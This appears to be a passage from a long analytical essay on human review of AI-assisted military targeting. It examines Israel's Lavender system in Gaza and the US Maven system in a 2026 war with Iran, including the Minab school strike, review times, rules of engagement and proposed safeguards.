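|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | 6 intelligence officers | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | That an alleged junior militant was male |
| Washington Post | More than a dozen people, and documents | 3 minutes to 5 hours | Usually one human source; at times only the target's sex, or nothing |
| Kingsley | More than 100 people, and military orders | No overall figure | Anything from overheard evidence to a listing in Lavender, depending on the unit |
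| IDF | Its own rules | No figure | That the target met the legal definition, from an independent examination |

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because some units could have been careful and others careless, and the rules could have been stricter than the practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the conflicting accounts, notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The remaining disagreement is over whether commanders authorised the weaker checks, which the +972 sources allege and the military denies.

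Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Post's investigation, which supports them on the length of many reviews but also describes the male-only check. They also reject a slightly different claim from the one B. made. B. said that he chose to "invest" 20 seconds because the task needed no more, not that a deadline limited him to 20 seconds.

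### Were the reviewers short of time?

The military used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days, and five officers told the Times that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Elite units hunting senior figures had more time, but most intelligence units, especially those in infantry divisions, had very little time to find tens of thousands of low-ranking militants.

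The shortage weakened the checks for civilians most. Tracing the phones of a building's other residents could take more than an hour, so officers often assumed that those residents had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood. On November 16, 2023, Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. The area was largely empty, so an estimate based on neighbourhood phone use would have suggested that only a handful of people were in the house. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were sheltering there and at least 42 died.

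Lack of time is a weaker explanation for B.'s short checks. At 20 seconds each, even 90 targets a day would have taken him only half an hour. Unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, he could have spent several minutes on each target.

A rough calculation for the wider operation also suggests that a 20-second review was avoidable. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war, and that by November 2 the IDF said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day. If each soldier worked eight hours a day, the centre had 2,400 working hours a day, or about 5 hours per target. Even if it had to vet ten recommendations for every target bombed, it would have had half an hour for each recommendation. These figures are upper limits, because the soldiers had other work and some units were far busier than others.

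The time pressure did not always come from the enemy. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about an invented war, gives its analyst three minutes to review the evidence because an attack seems imminent. But many of the low-ranking militants on Israel's lists posed no imminent threat to its troops, and officers often waited for them to go home. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. Before one strike in November 2023, officers had time to check the target's location again, but nobody had done so for seven hours. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

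If time was the main problem, the army could have assigned more reviewers or had the software recommend fewer targets. Either would have helped the officers who were trying to count civilians.

### Or did they have too little to check?

More time would not have helped an officer who had to check only whether the target was a man. B. said that Lavender's most common error came from following a phone that a militant had given to his son, his older brother or some other man. All of them would pass the check. In an invented example, if Lavender wrongly marked 100 people and 5 of them were women, an officer who checked only for sex would catch 5% of the errors, whether the review lasted 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

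This also makes automation bias a poor description of what B. did. He knew that Lavender made mistakes, and by his account the army did not require officers to review its assessments independently. Training him to be more sceptical would probably have changed little while the army required only the male check. In the experiment with Israeli personnel described earlier, many participants were reluctant to accept an AI's recommendations, but a reviewer's reluctance doesn't protect anyone if the reviewer isn't asked for an opinion.

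The evidence for a policy of minimal checking is fairly good, at least for some units in the first weeks. Three news organisations reported versions of it. The Times and the Post also describe stricter checks in other units or periods, which suggests they were not simply repeating +972. But some sources may have spoken to more than one outlet, and no written order allowing reviewers to check only that a target was male has become public.

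To fix this, the army could specify what a reviewer must find. It could restore the rule requiring two human sources and add a hard stop that holds each target until an analyst has recorded both. It could also tell commanders where each recommendation came from. The Post's sources said that senior commanders did not learn whether an algorithm or a person had produced the intelligence, so they couldn't examine the algorithm's work more closely.

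### How much error and harm did commanders accept?

A careful reviewer can still approve a strike that kills many civilians if the rules allow it. At 1 p.m. on October 7, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters, according to the Times. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10.

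Better review of targets' identities can't prevent harm that commanders have already agreed to accept. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes under the new limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, and 10 of the targets are not militants. If reviewers caught all 10 errors, they would save those 10 people and up to 200 bystanders, but the other 90 strikes could still kill up to 1,800 civilians without breaking the limit. The actual toll of a strike could be far lower than the limit, or higher.

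Kahn and colleagues' argument is strongest here, although it treats two decisions as one: how certain officers must be that someone is a militant, and how many civilians they may endanger to kill that person. An army could be strict about one and lax about the other. The sources in Gaza say both standards were loosened.

This explanation also has the best evidence. The Times reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after October 7. It said it had always acted lawfully, and that Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians affected what precautions were feasible. Commanders could also reverse the change by order. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late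 January, they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, explain that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many people become targets. They conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law, which the IDF denies. Either way, an analyst reviewing one name at a time cannot change the threshold.

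### Inquiries without the review records

More recent evidence concerns the scale of the war more than the quality of review. The Associated Press (2025) found from internal company information that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 7 attack. The increase could reflect more careful analysis, more targets or both.

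In June 2026, a UN-commissioned inquiry accused Israel of deliberately shooting children and repeated its accusation of genocide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Independent U.N.-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim* (2026). Israel called the report a "libelous sham". The shootings it described were by snipers and small drones, so they can't show how analysts reviewed names for bombing.

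Israel's own investigators could get closer to establishing how well target review worked. In December 2024 the military said a panel was examining hundreds of strikes. By August 2026, according to TRT Haber's summary of +972's reporting, the panel had examined only about 150 cases and no senior officer had stood trial. Even a thorough inquiry into strikes that went wrong would miss the recommendations that reviewers rejected, which are also needed to judge the review.

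The IDF have not published a log of target reviews, if one exists. A useful log would record each recommendation and its score, the evidence the analyst opened, how long the review took, and whether and why the analyst rejected the recommendation. Investigators could check whether reviews were shorter on busy days, which would suggest a lack of time, or short even on quiet days, which would suggest policy.

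The log alone would not give a catch rate, because someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in reviews after strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use. Investigators would need to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected names using evidence that did not come from Lavender. Some of the rejected names may have belonged to militants, and nobody has published an estimate of how often reviewers wrongly rejected a militant.

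## Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States opened its 2026 war with Iran by striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Planners had prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and presents possible targets for people to approve. But they had put the school on their list before the war began, and it had been misidentified for years. The strike is therefore not clear evidence that the software picked the school or that nobody had time to object.

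### Checks before a strike

The US military distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff plan a strike days or months ahead, from dynamic targeting, in which they respond to something that has just appeared, such as a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Both require broadly the same checks before a strike is approved, but some are cut back when the target is about to move.

| Check | Question | What usually shrinks for an immediate target |
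|---|---|---|
| Target validation | Is this still the military object in the records, and is it lawful and useful to attack? | Review by intelligence staff who did not propose it |
| No-strike list | Is it a protected place, such as a school or hospital, or close to one? | Time to look for places missing from the list |
| Collateral-damage estimate | How many civilians could the strike harm, and would another weapon or hour harm fewer? | Time to watch who comes and goes |
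| Legal advice | Would the strike comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | Written analysis, which may become a spoken answer |
| Commander's approval | Is the military advantage worth the expected harm? | Time to reflect and consult |

The later checks depend heavily on the first. If the records describe a school as a naval building, nobody will find it on the no-strike list, and an estimate of civilian deaths may count the neighbours but not the pupils. The lawyer and the commander then get a file that appears to be in order but misidentifies the building. Minab was a planned target, so it should have had the fuller version of every check.

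### Directive 3000.09 and the international texts

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. According to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the directive is still in effect and leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a defensive system with an automatic mode like Patriot's can comply.

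The directive covers weapon systems, so most of it probably doesn't apply to Maven, which doesn't fire anything. A person who accepts Maven's recommendation must still order a strike with a separate weapon. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 cover AI more generally, but they use nearly the same phrase. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, but it doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

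International texts are no more specific about time. The Political Declaration on military AI, quoted by Kahn and colleagues and endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand these systems well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional text from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the same bias as far as possible. A state could claim to satisfy either passage by adding a training course. Training might help, although the West Point experiment could not establish that it made cadets resist bad advice.

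### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir later built the much broader Maven Smart System, which helps users find and prioritise targets, choose weapons and assess the results of strikes. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations, according to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

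Much of the time Maven saves is on clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, similarly reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 staff. That comparison covers output and doesn't show whether the 20 people caught as many mistakes as the larger cell.

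The US military also used large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, alongside the image recognition. Sources familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that these tools sifted data far faster than people could and flagged potential targets for commanders. The tools therefore influence which options a commander sees, even if they never make the final choice. The Pentagon and Anthropic have since gone to court over limits the company wanted on how the military used its technology.

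Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times put the accuracy of Maven's older image recognition at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the 2026 system. They also measure a different skill from the one that failed at Minab, where the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was.

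### How many seconds per target?

The published figures for Maven's speed measure different things. The Pentagon said that US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days, an average of about 500 a day. The other figures describe capacity. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command (Centcom) before the war, said that the system he built there could "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets every 24 hours. The highest figure, from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, is for targets processed, which are not necessarily attacked. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them.

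A thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a military-affairs website. This is right only if a single person or team makes every decision, one after another, without a break. The review-time formula gives very different answers depending on the number of reviewers, which the military has not published, so the staffing in this table is invented.

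| Assumed staffing | 500 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post, staffed around the clock | 173 seconds | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 3 lawyers working 12 hours each | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 20 analysts working 12 hours each | 29 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |

When every target needs several kinds of reviewer, the scarcest kind limits how fast targets can be reviewed. Twenty analysts could spend 14 minutes on each of a thousand targets, then pass them to three lawyers who had two minutes for each. Hiring more analysts, or giving them faster software, would only lengthen the lawyers' queue.

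The table assumes that staff review targets on the day of the strike. This assumption fits targets that have just appeared, but it fits the opening attack on Iran poorly because planners can review fixed sites in advance. If the same 20 analysts had a week to check 1,000 planned targets, they could spend about 100 minutes on each.

Manson's most worrying evidence is her account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, then came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as suggestions appeared. He could see little of why the system had flagged them. His behaviour is consistent with automation bias and with research suggesting that people check less when a machine is consistently accurate, but it is also consistent with the suggestions all being good. The account doesn't include how many bad suggestions he saw or how many of those he refused,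 so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

### The school at Minab

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, describe open-source analyses that found signs of a Tomahawk, a missile that no other country in this war has. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by March a preliminary American assessment had also found the United States responsible.

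The number of deaths is less certain. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's inquiry, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

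The target record was also almost certainly out of date. In 2013 the school building was part of a military compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the compound and a separate entrance to the school, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. As a result, the database still listed the building as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when planners loaded it into Maven.

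The military has not published its findings. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end". More than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) found that the military had still not given a final accounting. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials told Bloomberg in October that the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of finishing it, but would give it little reason to finish because the deadline would start only then.

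UN investigators reported in September that they had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

### Did AI contribute?

Anonymous officials have given two explanations. According to CNN's sources, as relayed by Straight Arrow News, the targeting systems warned that some Iranian records were old and needed review, but commanders approved some of those targets anyway for the sake of "expediency". Two sources said that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. In that account, the soft stop worked as designed and commanders overrode it.

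The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg emphasized Maven more. They said some Centcom staff had relied on it too much and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If staff took the absence of an alert to mean that the record was sound, they made an omission error.

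Both accounts could be true of different people, since a warning in one database may never have reached someone working in another. But officers who dismiss warnings need either a block that is harder to bypass or fewer pointless warnings. If staff expect an alert that the software cannot give, they need to be told about that limit or given software without it.

Neither account establishes that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the public reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack it. No public evidence shows that a language model misread the school's file, either. Staff working with paper lists from the same database would have seen the same wrong label, and militaries also struck misidentified buildings in wars before Maven. But the inquiry's officials said that Maven cut much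 of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Slower work might have given someone more chances to look at a photograph, though the public evidence doesn't show whether anyone would have.

The officials also said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. Time pressure probably did matter, but the missing check would have been short. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a record with a recent satellite image, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours each. Even a rushed headquarters could probably have found that time if it had required the check.

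Before the war with Iran, civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased when the military introduced Maven, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The investigation found no evidence that the software reduced the harm. This is a fair challenge to claims that AI targeting has already proved safer. But the timing does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes, their targets or the rules for approving them could also have changed.

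### The reviewers who were no longer there

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such mistakes. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the resulting programme, which began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025.

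About 200 people once worked on the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though a few posts were later refilled. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff shortages and partly because of a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, so the target could go forward without one.

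The formula shows how much the cuts reduced the time available for each target. One adviser working 12 hours a day for a week would have about five minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while ten advisers would have about 50. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. The officials close to the inquiry were less sure that it would have raised questions about the Minab site. I think a team mapping civilian life would probably notice a school, though 1,000 targets are a lot to map.

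### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon has responded to concerns about AI by saying that people remain in charge. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions. Cooper has likewise said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Everything public about Minab is consistent with this. People approved the target, and they had the authority and the means to refuse it. But they did not have an accurate description of the building, and requiring their approval could not provide one.

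Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club, which has an obvious interest in the subject, paraphrases one witness as saying that an approval button does not prove effective control. Approval may become a formality if systems produce results faster than an operator can assess them, especially when the operator handles several systems at once.

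Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. This is more useful than asking only whether a human made the decision, because a human could have made it while relying unreasonably on either one.

### Redesigning the review

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had caught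 some anomalies.

These changes address the failure at Minab quite directly, but Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so an error can remain in them after Maven flags it. Staff who already trusted Maven to flag outdated records when it couldn't may trust it even more now. Nobody outside the military can tell how often it misses a bad record or flags a good one.

War on the Rocks goes further and proposes using AI as a permanent opponent that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. An example from Andrew Moore, Centcom's first AI adviser, relayed by Young Journalists Club, shows why it matters to tell the AI to look for objections. An analyst suspects a house because a black pickup truck is parked nearby, and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. Within seconds it returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm the suspicion, but the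 house is the wrong target. Many of the items may come from one original source, just as Petrov's five missile reports all came from one satellite system. An AI opponent that reads the same outdated database would have the same weakness, so it needs separate information, such as recent images.

The same article recommends that allied governments agree which judgements should stay human. It draws on British practice, in which a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser says whether they should. Killing a commander might be lawful and still wreck secret ceasefire talks, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. Reserving that judgement for people seems sensible, but it would not have saved the school, because people already made the final decision there. A rule requiring a named person to confirm a building's current use from evidence no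 more than a few months old would have addressed the problem more directly.

A log of rejections would be cheap to keep and would take operators almost no time. If a unit accepted all of 3,000 suggestions, its commander would have reason to review a sample. The log would also record near misses. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Knowing which check stops a mistake like that is as valuable as knowing which one failed at Minab. But a high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that operators are reviewing suggestions well, and officers who know their rejections are being counted may reject a few good targets to look diligent.

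More review time is the hardest proposal to assess, because delay can also lead to deaths. American planners wanted the first strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a missile launcher that survives an extra hour may fire at a base or a city. War on the Rocks concedes that the argument for matching an adversary's speed is "not necessarily wrong". Patriot units faced the same difficulty when they needed permission to fire after the 2003 shootdowns.

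The harm from delay varies greatly between targets, though, and the inequality for hospital pauses applies here too. Suppose that 1% of targets with old records are really civilian sites, that a second look finds half of these, and that striking one by mistake kills 150 people. Each second look then saves 0.75 lives on average, so it is worthwhile if delaying a correct strike leads to fewer than about 0.76 deaths. Delay could easily lead to more deaths than that if the target is a launcher preparing to fire, but probably far fewer if it is an office building that has stood in the same place since 2013, unless the people inside were about to direct an attack.

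If a fixed target's record is too old, a hard stop could therefore hold the target until an analyst has looked at a recent image. Moving launchers could go through a faster review. The trigger would be a date in a database, so it wouldn't depend on software or a hurried officer detecting something odd. Planners could still strike the other targets on the first day and leave the held ones for the second. They would lose some surprise, and a senior officer would need the power to lift the hold in an emergency. If that officer could lift it for a whole list at once, officers would soon dismiss the hold as they do other warnings.
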